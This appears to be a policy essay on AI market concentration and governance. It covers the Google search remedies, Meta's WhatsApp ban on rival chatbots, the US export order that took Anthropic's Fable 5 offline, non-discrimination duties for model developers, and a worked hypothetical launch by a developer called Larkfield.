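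The effect so far is small. The judgment took effect on 3 February 2026, but MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reports that by late May Google had not yet had to share any data. The court's technical committee still had to settle the licence terms, the privacy safeguards and the criteria for who qualifies. On 30 October Mehta was "increasingly concerned" about the delay, according to the headline of *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (Koenig, 2026). *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in November the committee told him AI companies could receive Google's results while a block prevented "grounding", which means giving a model search results as the source material for its answers. Under such a block, a chatbot maker could show people Google's results but couldn't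 use them to build its answers, which is probably the use it wants most.

Both sides have appealed. Google wants the whole ruling overturned or, failing that, AI companies denied access to the data, arguing that their products "did not even exist" in the period the lawsuit covered. The government wants the appeals court to reverse the refusal to ban payments, but is no longer seeking the sale of Chrome. They jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

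Vaheesan (2026) argues in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that the courts found serious violations and then left Google with the means it had used to commit them. He works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government. He extends this criticism to a second case, about the software that sells advertising space on websites. The judge in that case also found an illegal monopoly and in September 2026 declined to order a sale. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) lists what she ordered instead, including connections to an open industry standard, a way for publishers to export their data and six years of monitoring.

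Mehta's caution has a legal basis, because US courts require stronger proof of causation for more drastic remedies. The search experiment described earlier casts doubt on whether his milder remedies will work, since its model predicted that sharing Google's data would barely change Bing's market share. But Bing is an established search engine, and an AI company with no index of its own may gain more from the data.

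### Meta's ban on rival chatbots

Competition authorities moved much faster against Meta because they used interim orders. In October 2025 Meta changed the terms of the WhatsApp interface that businesses use to message customers, barring general-purpose AI assistants. Those already using the interface had until 15 January 2026. A bank could still use a chatbot to answer its customers, but OpenAI could no longer offer ChatGPT as a contact in WhatsApp. Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, stayed in the app.

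Meta told critics that it had built the interface for businesses to serve their customers, that chatbots put a heavy load on its systems, and that people could reach rival assistants through app stores and websites. These are fair points, but Meta AI kept access to users inside WhatsApp that no competitor could now get. OpenAI and Microsoft announced that their assistants would leave WhatsApp by the deadline.

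The Italian competition authority was already investigating how Meta had built Meta AI into WhatsApp. In November 2025 it extended that investigation to the new terms, and on 24 December it announced an interim order requiring Meta to suspend them in Italy. On 12 January 2026, three days before the deadline, Brazil's competition authority, CADE, opened its own case and ordered a suspension. Meta responded by exempting Italian and Brazilian phone numbers from the ban. The Brazilian order was challenged in court, but CADE's tribunal upheld it in March.

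On 4 December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation covering the rest of the European Economic Area. On 9 February 2026 it formally told Meta it intended to impose interim measures. In March, before the Commission had imposed any, Meta offered to admit rival assistants in Europe for 12 months in return for a fee on their messages.

A fee can exclude a rival almost as well as a ban. Suppose that Meta charges 5 cents for each reply and that someone asks an assistant 20 questions a day:

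20 × 30 × €0.05 = €30 a month

Few providers could pay that fee for a free user, and it is more than a typical $20 subscription. Meta can reasonably recover the cost of carrying the messages, so a regulator would have to compare the fee with that cost and check whether Meta AI pays the same fee. If it doesn't, rivals have regained access on terms they may be unable to afford.

The interim orders kept smaller assistants connected to their existing users, which a final ruling years later could not have done. But they protected only people in the places where they were issued, and they couldn't make a provider return after it had shut down its WhatsApp service.

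### The order that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

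Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the order as an "is informed" letter, which lets the department privately tell one company that it needs an export licence. In it, he threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order's two legal grounds are a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

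Anthropic and the government describe the factual grounds for the order differently. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers who found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic tested weaker models, including some from competitors, and found that they could identify the same software flaws. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. The two accounts could both be true, since the report may have prompted the evaluation. The government has not published the evaluation, so outsiders can't tell how great the danger was.

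The restrictions ended in two steps. On 26 June a second letter let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June a third letter removed the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. By then it had added a filter against the reported technique, which also caused more false alarms in ordinary programming work. It had also promised the government early access to future frontier models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

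The order's legal basis was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that export rules have traditionally applied to handing over the technology itself, whereas someone who prompts a model never sees its weights or code. The government could answer that distillation lets foreign laboratories extract a model's abilities from its answers. But the same rules exempt the machine-readable form of ordinary software from the controls on release to foreign nationals in the United States, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. Mayer Brown adds that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and that a bill then before Congress would have created the power to control such use. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order struck down.

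Whether or not the order was legal, it worked within hours because one company controlled all access to Fable 5. A letter could not have recalled an open-weight model. If Fable 5 had been as dangerous as the government feared, the ability to shut it off so quickly would have been a strong argument for hosted access. Competition law has no comparable way to stop an immediate threat.

The same switch gives a government power over everyone who depends on the model. Kessler confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, did not have to approve the letter. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that private letters to single companies were replacing open rules for all. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the administration's scheme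 for early government access to frontier models. The scheme is officially voluntary, but a company that has watched a competitor's product disappear overnight may not feel free to decline. On 26 June another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, saying the government had requested this.

The order also came soon after a public clash between the administration and Anthropic over military use of Claude. The Stimson Center argues that this made a political motive harder to rule out, and that foreign governments learned how easily Washington could cut them off from American AI. It expects some of them to turn to Chinese models. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

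Anthropic's own design also made the damage wider, because it had not verified users' identities and so could not keep the models running for only US citizens and permanent residents. Doing so would have required collecting proof of nationality from a huge number of people, and a government could use such records for other purposes.

### How long each correction took

| Case | Conduct | First official action | Remedy | Delay after first action | Observed effect |
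|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google search, US | Exclusive contracts for over ten years | Lawsuit, October 2020 | Judgment in force, 3 February 2026 | 5 years 3 months | Exclusive contracts banned; data sharing still not ready in late October 2026 |
| WhatsApp, Italy | New terms, October 2025 | Wider investigation, November 2025 | Interim order, 24 December 2025 | About 1 month | Italian numbers exempt |
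| WhatsApp, Brazil | New terms, October 2025 | Investigation, 12 January 2026 | Interim order, 12 January 2026 | None | Brazilian numbers exempt |
| WhatsApp, rest of Europe | New terms, October 2025 | Investigation, 4 December 2025 | Meta's offer, March 2026 | 3 months | Access for a fee |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US | Release, 9 June 2026 | Order, 12 June 2026 | Same order | Hours | Both models offline for everyone; Fable 5 back on 1 July |

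The differences mostly reflect how much each authority had to prove. Google got a full trial and a separate hearing on remedies, but Anthropic got no hearing before the order took effect. The Italian authority had to show only that the ban was probably unlawful and that the harm needed urgent action.

Only interim orders as quick as Italy's and Brazil's could arrive in time to help a builder that loses access to a model on 30 days' notice. A remedy that takes five years would come long after the model in dispute was obsolete.

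### What European law covers

The DMA has no category for generative AI. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) note in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* that the Commission recently decided against extending the Act to it. The Act does list virtual assistants, which might describe some chatbots, but a company has duties for a service only after the Commission designates it. The DMA therefore does not oblige Anthropic or OpenAI to supply builders or treat them equally.

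The Act does reach AI through services it already regulates. In July 2026 the Commission set binding rules that require Google to share anonymised search data with rival search engines and with AI chatbots that search the web (Southern, 2026, *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*). Rivals get new records every day for five years at prices based on cost (Rijo, 2026, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*). The records show roughly where each search came from, down to statistical regions that usually have 150,000 to 800,000 inhabitants. Google had wanted to remove more than 90 per cent of the unique queries.

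Privacy was a legitimate concern, since a rare query can identify the person who typed it. But a small search engine is least likely to collect rare queries by itself, so removing most of them would have made the data much less valuable. The Commission needed about six months to write these rules, but Google had had a general duty to share search data since March 2024. Even a rule that applies in advance may do little until a regulator specifies what compliance means.

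The Act requires Meta to let other messaging apps connect to WhatsApp, which is a designated service, but that duty doesn't extend to AI assistants. The Commission therefore had to open an ordinary competition case.

Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that the Data Act's switching rules protect customers who leave a provider but not customers whom a provider drops. A European builder in Cursor's position could have used the Act to retrieve its data, but not to keep its access to OpenAI's models.

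### Must a US developer supply a rival?

Brookings explains that under the Supreme Court's decision in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), even a monopolist may generally refuse to deal with a competitor. The court worried that forced sharing would discourage companies from investing. An older decision, *Aspen Skiing* (1985), left a narrow exception to this rule when a monopolist ends a profitable arrangement with a rival and gives up money to weaken that rival.

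Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access to Claude in 2025. As in the Aspen case, the seller had been supplying the buyer voluntarily, and the buyer wanted to keep paying. But the Aspen exception applies only to monopolists. Anthropic had an estimated 40 per cent of enterprise spending at the end of 2025, with two strong competitors, and US courts seldom find a monopoly at that share. A builder that loses access can sue for breach of contract, but the standard contracts allow most cut-offs.

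*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* gives this as one reason to prefer rules made in advance. Courts have narrowed the relevant doctrines over four decades, and each lawsuit corrects the conduct of only one company. California will have its own ban on monopolisation from 2027, but that law also targets dominant firms.

### A duty to treat builders alike

Ramzanali and Wheeler propose to close the gap with a duty of non-discrimination. Ramzanali directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group, and Wheeler chaired the US Federal Communications Commission. Under their proposal, model developers could still make their own applications, but they could not discriminate unjustly in price, speed or quality of service, cut off a customer because it competes with them elsewhere, or use customers' data to copy those customers' products.

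*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) turns the idea into a draft statute. It would ban "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between customers who are "similarly situated", and it counts the developer's own applications as customers. If two coding tools buy the same volume on the same service tier, they would have to get the same price, speed, usage limits and model versions, even if the developer owns one of them. A much larger buyer could still get a discount, because its situation differs.

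The draft would also bar developers from favouring their own or their partners' applications when computing power is short, charging customers for switching to another model or using several, or forcing customers to buy unrelated products. Developers would have to publish their prices, their grounds for refusing service and their rules on priority. They could still refuse to serve foreign adversaries and companies under sanctions, and the draft has an exception for fraud and security incidents.

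The model for this is the law on common carriers. American railways in the 19th century gave large shippers secret rebates, so a small oil refiner might pay far more than Standard Oil to ship a barrel on the same track. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 banned undue preferences and required railways to publish their rates. The Communications Act of 1934, whose wording Ramzanali and Rajan adapt, put similar duties on telephone companies. English courts had applied the principle to innkeepers since at least the 14th century.

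These precedents show that such duties can work, but that they can take a long time. Congress had to strengthen the railway law in 1903 and 1906 because rebates continued. AT&T had been under the 1934 duty for four decades when the government sued it in 1974 over conduct that included obstructing rivals who needed its local networks. The dispute ended with the company's break-up in 1984.

Ramzanali and Rajan see four ways to achieve neutrality. They prefer an act of Congress, though Brookings considers one unlikely to pass soon. The Federal Trade Commission could write a rule, but companies would certainly challenge it in court. Judges could impose neutrality on individual companies that violate antitrust law. Developers could adopt it voluntarily, though Ramzanali and Rajan doubt they would without pressure.

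### Refusals for safety

Developers sometimes have to refuse a customer on suspicion, before they have proof. A strict duty of equal treatment might force them to supply a suspected attacker, or to open a restricted programme such as Project Glasswing to every company that resembles a member. The draft's exceptions are meant to prevent this, but their wording needs revision. Read literally, the clause on malicious activity means that the law does not require developers to protect against it, though the clause is evidently meant to allow them to do so.

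Distillation is a harder case because the draft doesn't mention it, and a rival developer that buys API access isn't obviously different from any other large customer. Ramzanali and Rajan conclude that their rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. By the same reasoning, Anthropic might have had to sell access to OpenAI itself. A better rule would let a developer refuse customers who train competing models on its outputs, but only if it has evidence of that training and not just of a change of ownership.

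The exceptions must stay narrow, because a developer can describe almost any refusal as a safety measure. The duty to publish grounds for refusal helps, since a regulator could check whether the developer applies those grounds as strictly to its business partners as to its competitors.

### Judging equal service

A railway regulator could compare two prices for carrying the same barrel on the same route, but requests to a model differ in length, difficulty and timing. Suppose the developer's own application gets its answers in 4 seconds on average and a builder's application in 9, but the first requests 400 tokens at a time and the second 900. Both receive 100 tokens a second, so a regulator who compared only the response times could mistake the difference for discrimination.

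Prices are even harder to regulate when the developer sells to itself. In the earlier example, a customer ran $139 worth of tasks a month on a $100 subscription. To match that offer without a loss, a builder would need a discount of at least 28 per cent on the API price, even if it had no other costs. The regulator would have to decide whether the subscription gives the developer's own application a hidden discount of that size, or whether light users' fees cover the difference. It would need access to the developer's internal accounts to do so. Telephone regulators had such access, but AI regulators mostly lack it.

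Such problems make small differences hard to police, but the worst cases are easy to recognise. A regulator can see without modelling network speeds that a supplier has cut off one builder at five days' notice, or has given a new model to every large customer except its competitor. The regulator could begin with refusals, delayed releases and published prices, and leave disputes about milliseconds of delay for later.

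### Weaker incentives to invest

Training a frontier model is expensive, and a developer may count on profits from its own applications to pay for it. If the developer must treat competitors equally from the first day, it may earn less and invest less. In the earlier illustration of a chip shortage, equal treatment cost the developer 22 per cent of launch revenue.

The proposal reduces this drawback by letting a developer charge as much as customers will pay, provided that it charges similar customers the same price. This protects the developer's income but limits how much the rule can help builders, since the developer could raise the API price for everyone and accept a paper loss on its own application. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that neutrality would increase innovation overall, because start-ups would invest more if no supplier could shut them down. That is plausible, but they do not measure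 either effect.

The burden on small developers is a stronger objection. The draft covers anyone who offers a foundation model and defines the term so broadly that it would include many simple statistical programs. It has no threshold for size or market share. A new company with three customers would have to publish every discount and might have to defend a special price for its first large client. These duties would make it harder for new companies to challenge the leaders. A threshold would solve this, as it does in the DMA.

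### A market whose leaders change

OpenAI's share of enterprise spending on models fell from half in 2023 to about a quarter two years later. Critics of regulation conclude that the threat of a better model already constrains the leading company, and that a law would lock in the structure of a market that is still changing.

Ramzanali and Rajan answer that changing leaders may amount to a "serial monopoly", in which each leader exploits its position for the few months it lasts. They add that early advantages could compound, especially if models begin to improve themselves. The serial monopoly argument is convincing for sudden refusals. Windsurf lost customers within weeks, so it didn't help that Anthropic's lead might end within the year. The argument is less convincing for prices, because a temporary leader that overcharges gives its customers a reason to switch to rivals.

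The market's history therefore provides stronger support for a duty not to cut off or delay competing builders than for detailed supervision of prices. A legislature could also give the duty an expiry date, or let it lapse for a developer whose share falls below the threshold, so that the duty does not continue after the developer has lost the power that justified it.

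## When to use design, when to use regulation

A legal duty to treat builders fairly would take some decisions away from developers, who know their products better than any regulator does. Whether that is worthwhile depends on when developers and regulators can each act, what they know, and who is harmed by their mistakes. Two theories from outside the study of AI help compare the two.

### Easy to change or well understood

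In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. People can easily change a new technology, but they don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* explains that he advised choosing technologies that people can correct later. He called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its control cost. When nobody could estimate that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, and he wanted several alternatives to stay available.

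In a coding tool's first month, its builder can switch model suppliers in an afternoon, but nobody can tell whether the current supplier will abuse its position. Three years later there may be clear evidence of abuse, but the builder has thousands of tests and instructions written for that supplier's model, so switching is much harder. Design choices can prevent this dependence early, while courts usually act late but with better evidence.

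Collingridge's advice supports different designs depending on which mistake a developer wants to be able to correct. A developer worried about misuse should choose structured access, because it can withdraw a hosted model but not published weights. If it is more worried about customers becoming dependent on it, publishing the weights is safer, because a customer with a copy always has an alternative to the developer's service.

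Collingridge also listed signs that a technology will be hard to correct, including long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure, and gave nuclear power and the US space shuttle as examples. Frontier data centres have all these features, so it is especially useful to keep the products that run in them easy to change. But Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge never explained how to identify the people a technology affects, or how they could influence decisions against more powerful interests. A developer can therefore follow his advice and still be the only one able to make corrections.

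### Who knows, who can pay and who will sue

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares safety rules that apply before an accident with lawsuits that follow one. It bases the choice between them on four factors: whether the company or the authority knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm it might cause, whether its victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. Lawsuits work well when the company understands the risk, has enough money and expects its victims to sue. Safety rules work better when the harm could exceed the company's assets, or when victims can't trace it to its source.

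Shavell wasn't writing about voluntary design choices, but his reasoning also shows when a developer's own interests will lead it to treat builders well. In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), a company spends x on care, and the probability of harm, p(x), falls as it spends more. Any harm costs society h. The company pays only if victims sue, which has probability q, and never more than its assets, y. It therefore minimises

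x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

while society would want it to minimise x + p(x) × h.

Suppose a developer wants to stop supplying a builder. Supplying it for another 90 days would cost the developer $300,000, but stopping now would cost the builder $1 million. The builder has a 50 per cent chance of suing successfully, and the contract limits damages to the past year's fees of $200,000. The developer's expected payment is

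0.5 × min($1,000,000, $200,000) = $100,000

The developer saves $200,000 if it stops supplying the builder, but this costs the builder $1 million. The developer may be rich, but the contract's limit on damages has the same effect as a lack of assets. Even if the builder were certain to win, the developer would pay only $200,000 and would still stop. Without the limit, the developer's expected payment would be $500,000, so continuing to supply the builder would be cheaper.

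Shavell (2008), however, notes in *Liability for Accidents* that customers who fully understand a product's risks will pay less for a risky one, which gives its maker a reason to be careful even without lawsuits. A large builder can bargain in this way, but a small builder that clicks to accept standard terms can't, nor can a clinic that uses the builder's app and has no contract with the developer.

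Rules set in advance have a different weakness, because a regulator usually has to set one standard for everyone. In the earlier example of two companies that lose a supplier, the first needed 5 days to restore its features and the second needed 80. A legal minimum of 45 days' notice would be 40 days too long for the first and 35 days too short for the second. In Shavell's model, combining a rule with liability is usually best. The rule can then be less strict, because the threat of damages makes the companies that could do the most harm do more than it requires. But if liability is too weak, adding it to the rule achieves nothing. A legislature that wants a short minimum notice period should therefore also restrict how far developers' contracts can limit damages.

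Ability to pay matters most for disasters, since a start-up worth $50 million can't compensate the victims of a billion-dollar attack. A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make frontier developers share residual liability, on the model of the guaranty associations that protect customers of failed insurers. However, Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* argues that more liability may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, and that rules set in advance are therefore urgent.

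### Where each works better

Companies can usually act faster than governments. Anthropic dropped its hidden limits on Fable 5 within about a day, while the final judgment in the US lawsuit over Google's search contracts took effect more than five years after the suit was filed. Governments can also act quickly when they use emergency powers, as they did with the export order that took Fable 5 offline within hours.

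Developers also know more about their products than regulators do. Almost nine months after the Google judgment took effect, the committee carrying it out was still settling basic licence terms, although Google's engineers already knew how the data was organised. A regulator may know more about dangers that all developers face, for instance because it has intelligence about attackers. Shavell shows in an extension of his model that rules can in that case correct for companies that underestimate a risk.

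Regulation applies to more companies than one company's design choices do. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research covers only Anthropic, whereas the EU's Data Act gives customers of competing cloud providers the same right to switch providers.

Design is easier to reverse than regulation, which helps when correcting mistakes but hurts anyone who needs to rely on a company's promise. OpenAI could abandon its plan to cut off Cursor without asking a court or legislature, and it could have abandoned a promise to keep supplying Cursor just as easily.

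Regulation has a better claim to legitimacy when the people affected can take part, learn the reasons for a decision and appeal. Anthropic decided which organisations could join Project Glasswing and announced no way for rejected organisations to appeal. Governments can also fail to meet these conditions, as one did when it issued the export order in a private letter without explaining why the restrictions were necessary.

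The choice between design and regulation may depend most on companies' incentives. Anthropic gained from giving away the Model Context Protocol (MCP) because its customers got more tools. Meta had no such reason to admit rival chatbots to WhatsApp, and did so only after competition authorities intervened. Design is therefore the better choice where the company benefits from spreading power or loses little by it. Regulation is needed where the company profits from excluding others who cannot recover their losses or easily leave.

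### What a company can't take back

The main weakness of design is that a company that spreads power through it can later take that power back. In OpenAI's published principles, Altman promises to resist the concentration of power, but under another principle the company must be ready to update its positions. He promises openness about changes, so outsiders would get an explanation but could not block them. A company that wants others to rely on its promises needs a stronger way to bind itself.

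Published criteria help outsiders notice when a company breaks its own rules and when the rules themselves are bad. Critics used the disclosure in Fable 5's system card to get the secrecy policy reversed. But a company can rewrite its criteria, as Meta did in October 2025 when it changed its terms for businesses on WhatsApp to exclude AI assistants that were already using the service.

OpenAI kept supplying its models to Cursor throughout the 76-day contractual notice period and beyond, while Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice. A long notice period in standard terms may give customers less protection than it appears to, because the developer may be able to change those terms. If a developer promises 180 days' notice but can change its terms after 30, it can shorten the notice period before giving notice. The contract should therefore say that existing customers keep the longer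 period.

Irrevocable licences are stronger, but each covers only the version released under it. The Apache 2.0 licence expressly makes its copyright permission irrevocable, while the MIT licence doesn't use the word. Z.ai's MIT licence for GLM-5.2 still applies, but Z.ai didn't release GLM-5.3 under the same terms.

Foundation ownership protects a protocol against a sale or a change of mind by the company that created it. Anthropic donated MCP to a foundation a year ago and the arrangement is still in place, though no serious conflict has tested it.

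Outside appeal has the weakest record because developers have hardly tried it for access decisions. An appeal helps a builder only if the builder's supply continues until the appeal is decided.

### When developers agree on access terms together

A developer that binds itself may lose business to less generous competitors, so it has a reason to seek an agreement that binds them too. Such an agreement can break competition law. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains the problem for a joint halt to AI development. US courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors but condemn some kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering the reasons for them. An agreement between developers to refuse the same customers would raise similar concerns, because it would restrict who can buy.

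A safety motive might not make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence. Felstead points out that the features that make an agreement effective, such as firm commitments and penalties for leaving, also help to prove that it exists. Developers run little legal risk if each decides alone, more if they sign separate contracts with a shared auditor, and the most if they make a formal agreement.

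The antitrust risk also depends on what companies cooperate on. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares technical warnings about threats and flaws to the cybersecurity information that, in 2014, US authorities said companies could generally share. It associates greater antitrust risk with agreements on release timing, deployment conditions and technical standards. Companies can be unsure of the law even when they only share warnings. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information about distillation without being sure what they could lawfully share.

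European carmakers cooperated on technology to reduce emissions but agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about $1 billion for that agreement, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. By analogy, developers could more easily defend a joint promise to give builders at least 30 days' notice than an agreement to give no more than that.

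Companies that make an agreement with each other risk private lawsuits even if the authorities approve it. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the complaint relies heavily on public statements the four companies made on a single day, 12 September. The claim is unproven, but companies that lose such cases can owe three times the damage they caused.

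Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let competitors discuss safety. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. In the same article, Aidan Gomez of AI company Cohere objects to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules under a waiver. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted official guidance. The general US guidance on cooperation between competitors is no longer in force, but Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports that the authorities began work on a replacement in February.

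Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that existing US laws on joint research give only partial protection. A developer that wants to act now can adopt terms independently or ask the Justice Department to review a specific joint plan. Felstead thinks a statute is the cleanest solution, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring.

### Using law and design together

The law can require a particular design. In the case over Google's advertising software, for example, the judge ordered Google to provide data exports and connections to an open standard. Legal 500 notes that she also barred AdWords from favouring Google's own tools when it bids. These orders make it easier for publishers to use competing products, whereas a fine would have left the software unchanged.

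Design can make the law easier to enforce. If a developer records when each customer receives a new model, how fast it runs for them, and the reason for any refusal, a regulator can check a complaint in days. Such records also raise the chance that a wronged builder will win in court (q in Shavell's model). A developer that fears lawsuits has a reason not to keep these records, so the law should require them. Data exports and open protocols help too, because a court order to open a market does little unless customers can move their data and rivals can connect their products.

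*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes another combination, in which private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, would certify developers that opt in. Certified developers would get protection from liability when customers misuse their models. Certifiers could learn about new models faster than a legislature can. But competing certifiers might attract developers by being lenient, and the liability protection would weaken developers' financial incentive to prevent harm. The government would therefore have to inspect the certifiers' work and withdraw authorisation from those that overlook serious problems.

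### One launch from start to finish

Suppose a developer called Larkfield launches a strong coding model, its own coding app, and a restricted-access security version of the model that finds and exploits software flaws. Larkfield wants builders to trust it but also wants its app to succeed. It adopts the promises below without negotiating them with competitors, and puts them in signed contracts wherever it can.

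| Decision | What Larkfield can bind itself to | What only law can secure | What an outside judge checks after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of release | A foundation holds the coding model's weights and publishes them after 12 months unless a safety panel objects | Power to stop a dangerous release by any developer | Whether the foundation published on time, or the panel gave good reasons for delay |
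| Admission to the security version | Published criteria, an answer within 14 days and an outside appeal | The same right of appeal at every developer | Whether rivals had the same chance as similar applicants |
| Price | 90 days' notice of increases; the same API price for its own app in its accounts | Compulsory access to those accounts, and a ban on margin squeezes | Whether an equally efficient builder could match the app's price |
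| Terms for builders | 180 days' notice; new models at most 14 days after its own app; a higher limit on damages | Equal treatment by competing developers, and urgent court orders | When each builder got each model, and why Larkfield refused anyone |
| Defaults and exits | MCP support and a full export of projects and settings | Limits on what phone and office software companies do with defaults | How long customers need to get a project working elsewhere |

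The promise to publish the weights requires the foundation to protect its copy as well as Larkfield does, because an early leak would make the safety panel's decision pointless. The security version stays hosted, because nobody could withdraw published weights from attackers.

After a year, the judge finds that the foundation published the weights on time. A test group of customers exported their projects in about two hours but needed 12 days to get them working properly with a rival's model. The export therefore meets Larkfield's promise, and the remaining delay comes mainly from differences between the models.

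The records on builders show a worse problem. When Larkfield updated its model, its own app got the new version at once. Builders that don't compete with the app waited 9 days, and those that do waited 23. A chip shortage might explain a 9-day wait for all builders, but not the extra 14 days for competitors. The 23-day wait also exceeded Larkfield's own 14-day limit, so the competing builders can claim damages under their contracts.

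The app costs customers $40 a month. The average customer's usage would cost $36 at API prices, and an efficient builder has other costs of $10 per customer. A builder that charged the same price would earn

$40 − $36 − $10 = −$6

A builder that matched the price of Larkfield's app would lose $6 a month on each customer. Larkfield's accounts show the same loss for the app, because Larkfield charges it the full API price. Larkfield has kept its promise about accounting, but it can cover the loss with profits from its API, which builders can't do. Its promises don't forbid this, so preventing it would take a law against margin squeezes.

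For the security version, Larkfield admitted 10 of the 40 applicants that sell rival coding tools (25 per cent) and 110 of the other 160 (69 per cent). The rivals may have had weaker security, so the judge gives their 40 files, without names or product details, to a reviewer who applies the published criteria. The reviewer would admit 24, which is 14 more than Larkfield did. Larkfield must now explain the difference, and the appeal panel can admit any applicant that Larkfield turned away without a good reason.

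In the second year, a large cloud company buys Larkfield. The new owner can change the published admission criteria on its first day. It can't recall the coding model's weights, and it must give existing builders 180 days' notice because their contracts remain in force. It can offer new builders worse terms unless the law forbids it. It must give the foundation the next model's weights only if Larkfield's agreement covers future models.
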